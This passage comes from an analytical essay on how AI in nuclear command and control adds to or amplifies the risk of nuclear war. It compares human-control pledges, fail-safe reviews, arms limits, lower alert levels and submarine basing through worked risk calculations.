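The last row applies the treatment's harm only to people who would not otherwise have had the complaint, because the treatment cannot cause it in someone who would have had it anyway. In the trial, this group was 98% of patients, and 97/98 of them stayed free of the complaint. In the new population the group is 90%, so 0.90 × 97/98 = 89.1% of people stay free of it.

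A constant risk ratio would require the treatment to harm 5 of those 90 people, or 5.6%, whereas it harmed only about 1% of the corresponding group in the trial. Huitfeldt and colleagues see no reason why a drug should become five times as harmful to people who would otherwise have been well just because illness is more common in their population.

*Choice of effect measure, extrapolation, and decision-making in patient care*, a philosophy paper, illustrates the mechanism with Russian roulette, an example borrowed from Huitfeldt. One round kills one player in six. By the paper's calculation, the game raises players' risk of death by 16.5 percentage points if they have a 1% chance of dying from something else in the same period. If they have a 10% chance, it raises the risk by only 15 points, because more of them would have died anyway. In both groups, five sixths of the players who would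 otherwise have lived survive the game.

An independent new route to nuclear war works like the revolver. To get through T years, the world has to escape both the old routes and the new one, so

P(no war) = exp(−h₀T) × exp(−aT)

A new route that adds a constant hazard a multiplies the chance of avoiding nuclear war for T years by exp(−aT), whatever the background risk. Assuming a constant chance of escape is therefore the same as assuming a constant added hazard. If the added hazard is 0.2% per year, the factor over a century is 0.82. The chance of a century without nuclear war then falls from 74% to 61% if the background risk is 0.3% per year, from 37% to 30% if it is 1.0%, and from 5.0% to 4.1% if it is 3.0%. These are losses of about 13, 7 and 1 percentage points, although the added hazard is the same in each case. Over a single year, when war is unlikely, the loss is close to 0.2 points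 in all three cases. Huitfeldt and colleagues prove more generally that, for rare outcomes, a constant chance of escape implies a nearly constant difference in risk.

The recommendation to use the escape measure for harmful exposures in general would fail for an amplifier. It assumes that whatever makes people susceptible is equally common in both populations and unrelated to their background risk. But lost decision time does its harm in years with crises or serious false alarms, when the background risk is already high. A multiplier of 1.3 on the annual risk multiplies the chance of a century without nuclear war by 0.74 if the background risk is 1.0% a year, and by 0.41 if it is 3.0%, so a factor estimated at one background risk cannot be used at another.

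Huitfeldt and colleagues also write that nobody has proposed a plausible biological mechanism that would guarantee a constant risk ratio. The fault tree for nuclear war does provide a mechanism for a constant ratio, because the probabilities along each route multiply. This is consistent with their deeper point that a mechanism is needed to justify assuming a constant ratio.

The method also requires that the exposure protect nobody from the outcome it causes in others. Warning software that prevents some familiar false alarms but causes new ones fails this condition. Suppose the software removes a fifth of the background risk and adds 0.2 percentage points of new risk. It breaks even when the background risk is 1.0%, but at 0.3% it removes only 0.06 points and still adds 0.2. A government that adopted it when the background risk was 0.3% would therefore increase its total risk, even though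 the same software did no net harm at 1.0%.

### Averaging over a background nobody knows

So far the background risk has changed from one known value to another, but nobody knows its value even today. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.3% or 3% per year, the two ends of Hellman's range, and that AI's only effect is a new route that adds 0.2%.

If the background risk is 0.3%, the new route makes up 0.2/0.5, or 40%, of the total hazard. If the background risk is 3%, the share is 0.2/3.2, or about 6%. The average of the two shares is 23%.

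Suppose that a nuclear war breaks out next year. The chance that it came by the new route is about 11%, rather than 23%, because the outbreak is evidence that the background risk was high. War is more than six times as likely in the dangerous world as in the safer one (3.2% against 0.5%), so after a war there is an 86% chance that the world was the dangerous one, where the new route accounts for a smaller share of the risk. Dividing the new route's average contribution by the average total risk (0.2/1.85) also gives about 11%.

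The two percentages have different uses. An analyst who expects future research to settle the background risk should expect to attribute 23% of the hazard to the new route, on average, once it does. Closing the route would reduce a government's present estimate of the chance of war next year by 11%. An investigator who knows only that a war has just begun should also use 11%, as the probability that the war came by the new route.

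The estimate also depends on the period considered. If war breaks out within the next century, the chance that it came by the new route is 16%. With no time limit, the chance rises to 23%, because war would eventually break out in both worlds and so would no longer be evidence of which world it was.

This disagreement does not arise for an amplifier, because its share is 1 − 1/m at every level of background risk. Learning that a war has occurred does not change that share, provided the multiplier is known and is the same in both worlds. Uncertainty about the background therefore most affects estimates of how much new routes matter relative to everything else, while the estimate of their size stays at 0.2 points.

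### What to ask forecasters

Forecasters disagree about the background risk far more than Hellman's range suggests. For the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), researchers held three workshops in 2024 with 36 participants, including nuclear experts, country specialists and skilled forecasters. In each workshop, participants considered four imaginary crises that began with 25 deaths and involved the United States and either North Korea, Russia or China. They estimated the chance that each crisis would escalate from one level of violence to the next.

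Participants' answers typically differed by many orders of magnitude. In one Chinese scenario, their estimates of the probability of all-out nuclear war were twenty orders of magnitude apart. If that crisis happened once a second, such a war would break out after an average of eleven seconds by one participant's estimate and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

When backgrounds differ this much, forecasters can agree on how much risk AI adds but report very different percentage increases. Suppose two forecasters both believe that AI adds 0.2 percentage points per year. If one puts the background at 0.3% and the other at 3%, the first would report a 67% increase and the second a 7% increase. The same problem arises in radiation research, where *Radiation dose rate effects* warns that the relative risk from a given dose may differ between groups of exposed people just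 because their background cancer rates differ.

The statement "AI raises the risk by 30%" is ambiguous whatever the background risk. If that risk is 1%, the statement could mean a relative increase, to 1.3%, or an increase of 30 percentage points, to 31%. Few people would intend the second meaning for a yearly risk, but the two are easier to confuse when probabilities are larger. The Carnegie Endowment quotes Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, on the possibility that Russian nuclear use "went from 5 to 15 per cent" during the war in Ukraine. The risk rose by ten percentage points, but it also tripled. With a background risk of 1%, adding ten points would give 11%, while tripling would give 3%.

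A forecast also needs a stated time period. Carnegie's researchers asked about the whole length of a crisis. Some nuclear experts said that a one-year limit would hardly have changed their answers, because they expected events to move fast. The forecasters mostly expected a slower crisis and said they would have given lower probabilities with that limit. Because the question set no time limit, the two groups were partly estimating the risk over different lengths of time.

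A better question would specify two levels of background risk and ask for an estimate at each. Suppose that, without the AI effects under discussion, there were 10 chances in 1,000 of a nuclear war next year. How many would there be with them? Now suppose that every old route were three times as dangerous, so that there were 30 chances in 1,000 without those effects. How many would there be with them? Someone who agreed with the running example would answer 15 and 41. The AI effects therefore add 5 chances at the lower background and 11 at the higher one. The addition grows by 6 when the background grows by 20, so the multiplier is 1 + 6/20, or 1.3. At the lower background, the amplifiers account for 3 of the 5 extra chances, leaving 2 in 1,000, or 0.2%, for new routes.

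A third version could raise the background risk through crises alone, to test whether the forecaster thinks the AI danger depends on a crisis. These questions are hard. Some of Carnegie's participants struggled with conditional probabilities even after an explanation and practice, which is a reason to express chances in whole numbers and limit the number of versions.

The study offers some hope that people who disagree about the level of risk can still agree about proportions. Its researchers calculated how much a 1% cut in the probability of each step would reduce the chance of all-out war. The steps' rankings were fairly consistent across the workshops, though the Carnegie Endowment attributes part of this consistency to how the researchers defined the measure.

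Carnegie also advises forecasters to give ranges and to round their estimates to one significant figure or even to the nearest power of ten. This advice is sensible for the overall risk, but such coarse rounding would distort an estimate of what AI adds. Rounded to one significant figure, the answers of 15 and 41 chances in 1,000 become 20 and 40. The excess would then be 10 at both backgrounds, so an analyst would conclude that AI had opened a large new route and amplified nothing. Forecasters should therefore estimate the excess directly, with its own range, and round only after the subtraction.

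## Which measures reduce which part of the risk

Few measures change every part of the total risk, h = m·h₀ + a, so governments can choose measures better if they know how much of the excess risk comes from new routes and how much from amplifiers. Even a perfect ban on machines that launch missiles would not give leaders more time in a crisis, and a perfect arms control treaty would not fix faulty warning software.

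| Measure | What it changes | Main term |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI deciding to launch | Launches that no human ordered | a |
| Testing of AI in NC3 | New kinds of false alarm and bad advice | a |
| Fail-safe reviews | Any fault that reviewers find and someone repairs | a |
| Limits on conventional AI that threatens nuclear forces | Chance of a first strike in a crisis | m |
| Limits on weapons that shorten warning | Chance that an alarm is still unresolved when time runs out | m |
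| Arms control and hotlines | Number of crises and the chance that each one escalates | h₀ |
| Missile submarines kept farther away, lower alert levels | Chance that a false alarm leads to a launch | h₀ |

### Promises of human control

Most official commitments cover only the decision to launch. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reported that China's official summary echoed the point, but that it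 was unclear whether talks or action would follow.

The statement doesn't define human control or give either country a way to check that the other is complying. It also doesn't cover anything that happens before the decision to launch, so a president who launches because software has falsely reported an attack would not be violating it.

In the running example, the 0.2 points of risk from new routes consist of 0.1 from false warnings, 0.05 from bad advice and 0.05 from delegated launch, all invented figures. A promise not to delegate the launch decision would therefore reduce the risk by at most 0.05 points, a quarter of the risk from new routes, even if every nuclear power kept it.

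American law goes a little further. A provision of the defence authorisation act for 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, begins with the opinion of Congress that AI could strengthen early-warning networks and make planning more efficient. It then makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", which include the working of the weapons, the checks that an order is genuine, and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. This covers a forged or garbled launch order, which the Biden–Xi statement does not mention. But the section contains no ban or penalty, and it does not cover software that misleads the president. AI Frontiers overstates the provision by listing it among laws and agreements that prohibit fully autonomous nuclear decisions.

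Congress may yet pass a real ban. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 act that would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the draft omits a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed. By mid-November Congress had not agreed on a final act. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the act's future uncertain, mainly because of disputes over total defence spending and Iran.

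Donald Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The Chinese state news agency reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to cooperate on keeping AI under human control. An understanding about all military decisions could in principle limit amplifiers as well as new routes. But "involved" could include a person who approves a list of targets without reading it. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted nine days later that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work.

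The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) reports a vote of 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. Control of the whole system would cover warnings and advice as well as the launch, so it would address all 0.2 points. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. They may have objected to other parts of the text, such as its reference to the eventual total elimination of nuclear weapons, but the vote suggests that promises covering more of the risk are harder to obtain.

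India accepts the narrower principle. One of its members of parliament told a UN disarmament debate in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). On 4 December, a conference of the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026) reported that all nine had boycotted the conference.

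### Testing and fail-safe reviews

In the invented figures, three quarters of the new-route risk comes from software that informs people, and such software is already in use. Daryl Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who said in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret large streams of data.

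In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams responds to this kind of use by calling on every country with nuclear weapons to carry out fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of nuclear and related systems, meant to make them as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Williams thinks it is unclear what human control means when leaders depend on AI-generated assessments or need AI to keep up with fast-moving events.

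She also argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that engineers can adequately test a technology before using it. Few people are qualified to replace those assumptions with better ones, because the developers of advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations and many nuclear operators don't understand the models.

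A review could greatly reduce the risk if it found the right fault. In the invented warning system, using one learned model for both the satellite and the radar data raised the added hazard from 0.1% to 0.5% per year. If reviewers discovered this and had engineers use separate models, the hazard would fall by 0.4 percentage points, more than all the amplifiers together add in the running example. They might also find a failing component unrelated to AI, and fixing it would lower the background hazard.

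Testing is better at finding some faults than others. Harmless events are plentiful, so engineers could run new software alongside the old for several years without letting it alert anyone, and count the alarms that only the new software would have raised. This would measure how often the new software adds a false alarm, the first step in the chain, but not how likely tired officers in a crisis would be to believe it.

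The Senate draft contains rules of this kind for autonomous weapons and military AI in general. Operators would need a way to intervene and take manual control. Testers would have to try the systems against adversaries who adapt, and the Pentagon would keep a record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If that record included AI in NC3, it would supply some of the figures that anyone calculating *a* now has to invent. But the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for the office responsible for this testing by two thirds.

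Banning AI from early warning would be simpler than testing it, but would also give up its benefits. Agahi suggests, for instance, that software could identify a false alarm by comparing the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles. In the earlier illustration, one such tool prevented as much risk as its errors added, so removing it would leave the total risk unchanged, while keeping it and halving its errors would reduce the risk by 0.05 points.

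Nobody has published evidence of how much a fail-safe review reduces the risk, and governments would keep most of the findings secret. But a government can review its own systems without waiting for a rival to agree.

### Limits on the forces that frighten a rival

Several amplifiers make up the multiplier, so reducing it takes several measures. In the earlier illustration, the amplifiers add 0.3 points. Ending the arms race alone would cut that by 0.15, removing the threat to second-strike forces by 0.10, and restoring decision time and removing misperception by 0.08. A treaty that kept AI from threatening nuclear forces would therefore leave two thirds of the amplification in place, even if everyone obeyed it.

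Such a treaty would be hard to verify if it limited software, since a program that tracks trucks can also track missile launchers. Limits on where a country puts its weapons might work better. In Geist and Lohn's example of the moving launcher, even an attacker with excellent tracking would need missiles stationed nearby, and a rival can watch for those.

The closest existing negotiations, the UN talks on autonomous weapons, concern machines that strike with little or no human oversight. A complete ban on such weapons might hardly change the multiplier, because software could find every launcher in a country and leave each shot to a human. Even that ban is distant. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that about 100 countries supported regulation, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, and the November 2026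 conference settled for up to two more years of discussion.

Spending is moving the other way. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, the Pentagon asked to raise the budget of the group that develops its uncrewed systems from $225 million to $55 billion in one year. Most of these weapons have no obvious connection with nuclear forces, but a rival that worries about its own submarines and launchers may still see them as a threat to its nuclear forces.

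AI Frontiers recommends regulating hypersonic missiles instead, because they are physical objects that already exist. Inspectors could count them more easily than they could examine an algorithm. Fewer such missiles would give leaders back some time to decide, including time to check for mistakes by AI warning software, so this measure would also slightly reduce *a*.

### Moving submarines away and lowering alert levels

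Barrett and colleagues estimated the effects of two measures against the background risk, using their fault-tree model of a US–Russian war caused by a false alarm.

One measure is for each country to keep its missile submarines far from the other's coast. Submarine missiles can fly as far as land-based ones, so the submarines could still retaliate, but their missiles would take as long to arrive as missiles from a silo. Warning systems would raise as many false alarms as before, and officers would resolve them no faster, but they would have more time to do it. By the earlier formula, the share of apparent submarine attacks that American officers failed to resolve in time would fall from 40% to 0.3%. For Russian officers, who now have effectively no time, it would fall from nearly 100% to about 1%.

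The other measure is to lower the alert level of nuclear forces part of the time, an idea Barrett and colleagues take from the arms control researcher Pavel Podvig. They assume in the model that a country on lowered alert would not launch on a false alarm. The table gives the median annual probability of war.

| Measure | Neither country | One country | Both countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines farther away | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
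| Lower alert half the time | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Submarines farther away, if leaders would launch only in a crisis | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Lower alert half the time, if leaders would launch only in a crisis | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

Moving the submarines achieves more, especially if leaders would never launch on a false alarm in calm times. In that case the median falls to a tenth, because the extra minutes matter most in a crisis, when a single unresolved alarm can count as a serious warning. Lowering alert levels cuts the risk roughly in proportion to the time spent at the lower level. That proportion is more reliable than the probabilities in the table, because the chance that leaders would launch is poorly known but affects the figures before and after the change in the same way.

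Podvig proposed keeping forces off alert most of the time. If both countries did this throughout every calm period, the median would fall from 0.009 to about 0.003, the same as if false alarms led to war only during crises.

Each measure could create a new danger. A country that had promised to keep its submarines away could take advantage of the other's lowered guard to prepare a surprise attack from close range, and there is no proven way to verify where submarines are without exposing them. A country that lowers its alert level has to keep this secret so that an attacker doesn't know when to strike. Barrett and colleagues recommend continually testing whether an adversary could detect lowered alert, because stability would suffer if one country learned to do so before the other. AI that combines satellite images with other intelligence could make this detection easier, which would weaken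 a measure meant to reduce the risk that exists without AI.

Both measures lower conditional probabilities. The probability of nuclear war by a given route is the product of the conditional probabilities along it, so halving one of them halves the probability of war by that route, including any increase caused by AI's effect on the others.

In the earlier illustration, launches on false warnings contribute 0.4% per year in calm periods and 0.2% in crises. Without AI, lowering alert levels half the time in every country concerned would halve this risk, a reduction of 0.30 percentage points. With AI, arms racing and lost decision time raise the crisis part to 0.32%, so the same measure would reduce the risk by 0.36 points. It would also halve the 0.1% from the invented warning software, because missiles that are off alert cannot be launched quickly after either a new or an old kind of false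 alarm. AI therefore increases the measure's total reduction from 0.30 to 0.41 points.

This assumes that governments would keep some forces off alert even in a crisis. They would probably put those forces on alert instead, and the measure would then reduce the risk only in calm periods.

### How one measure changes the value of another

Suppose a government could remove the new route, remove all amplification, or halve the background risk. In the running example, the total risk is 1.5% per year before any of these measures.

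| What the government does | Hazard left, % per year | Saving, points |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the new route | 1.30 | 0.20 |
| Removes amplification | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| Halves the background | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Halves the background and removes amplification | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Halves the background and removes the new route | 0.65 | 0.85 |

Halving the background saves 0.65 points rather than 0.50 because it also halves what the amplifiers add. For the same reason, halving the background and removing amplification together save 0.80 points, less than the 0.95 sum of their separate savings. Once the background has fallen to 0.5%, the amplifiers add only 0.15 points, so removing them saves 0.15 instead of 0.30. If the government removes amplification first, halving the background saves 0.50 points instead of 0.65. In general, cutting the background by a fraction c reduces the saving from removing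 amplification by c(m − 1)h₀.

Removing an independent new route lowers the risk by 0.20 points, however safe the background becomes. If the route depends on crises, removing it has less benefit when crises are rarer. For example, if half as many crises occurred, removing the AI alarm that leaders believe only in a crisis would lower the risk by only 0.10 points. Lower alert levels similarly reduce the benefit of removing any new route that relies on missiles being ready to fire.

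The best choice between removing the new route and removing amplification depends on the background. They save the same amount when a = (m − 1)h₀, which gives

h₀ = a / (m − 1) = 0.2 / 0.3 ≈ 0.67% per year

| Background, % per year | Remove new route | Remove amplification | Halve background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.195 |
| 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
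| 3.0 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.95 |

If the background risk is below 0.67%, removing the new route reduces the total risk more than removing amplification does. At 0.3%, it even reduces the risk slightly more than halving the background would. Hellman's range of 0.3% to 3% extends to both sides of 0.67%, so a government that has to choose without knowing the background should compare the average reductions. If 0.3% and 3% are equally likely, removing amplification reduces the risk by 0.5 percentage points on average, which is more than removing the new route does, even though it achieves less if the background is 0.3%.

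Reducing the background risk can also change which part is more important to remove. Amplification, at 1.0%, is initially larger than the new route. If a government first halved the background risk, amplification would fall to 0.5%, and removing the new route would then reduce the total risk more.

### Are pledges aimed at the wrong danger?

AI Frontiers calls efforts to keep AI away from nuclear weapons "purely symbolic". The commentary argues that Biden and Xi found it easy to agree because neither would ever have considered letting AI decide on a launch. It recommends that governments instead weaken the incentives for arms races, regulate hypersonic missiles and educate leaders about what AI can do.

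The running example supports this objection if we compare only the size of each reduction. A perfectly obeyed ban on machine launch would reduce the risk by 0.05 points, or by nothing in a state that was never going to build the machine. Restoring decision time and removing misperception would reduce it by 0.08, and ending the arms race by 0.15. These figures are invented, but anyone who thinks delegation is very unlikely would make the first one even smaller.

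The argument for a pledge is that governments can agree to it now and it requires them to give up almost nothing. Biden and Xi made their statement when talks between their officials on nuclear arms had stalled, and neither had to give up a weapon. A pledge is also easier to obtain before anyone wants to break it. A government that came to fear a disarming strike would have a motive to build an automatic launcher, and would then be much less willing to rule one out.

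That fear would also tempt a government to ignore a promise it had already made, and its rivals could not easily tell if it did. So a domestic law such as the Senate's proposed ban would probably restrain a government more than a pledge in a summit statement, since officials and contractors would have to break the law to build the system. A pledge would do harm only if governments treated it as enough. Williams has a similar worry about the debate over keeping humans in the loop, which she considers important but too narrow.

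A pledge might also lead to further agreements, although the evidence is thin. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing incidents that involve AI, and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The memorandum could reduce the background risk, because it could stop a confrontation from escalating whether or not AI was involved. The incident channel could reduce the risk from new routes if one country used it to warn the other that its software had malfunctioned. There is no evidence that either agreement resulted from the 2024 statement, and Trump said at the same summit that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

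The measures that AI Frontiers prefers would need agreement, or at least restraint, from the same governments. So would most measures to reduce the background risk, which suffered setbacks in 2026. New START, the last treaty capping the American and Russian arsenals, expired early in the year. In May the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended their review conference without a consensus, according to *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

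American law is an obstacle to one of the two measures in the fault-tree model. Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* explains that in December 2025 Congress made permanent its ban on deploying fewer than 400 intercontinental missiles, which it had previously renewed every year. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (S. 4784)* (2026), the Senate draft for 2027 reinforces that minimum and an existing ban on lowering the missiles' alert level. The ban does not cover submarines, so a president who wanted to try one of the two measures could more easily begin by moving submarine patrols. The draft also asks the Pentagon to brief Congress on its efforts to reduce nuclear risks with Russia and China.

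Cost and feasibility can therefore reverse any ranking by size. Suppose a government thinks a ten-year diplomatic effort has a 5% chance of halving the background risk, and a programme of testing and fail-safe reviews has a 50% chance of halving the risk from new routes. If they succeeded, the diplomacy would reduce the risk by 0.65 points and the programme by only 0.1. But the programme's expected reduction is 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05 points, while the diplomacy's is 0.05 × 0.65, or about 0.03. If the diplomacy had a 10% chance of success, its expected reduction would be 0.065 points, and it would be the better investment provided it cost no more than the programme.
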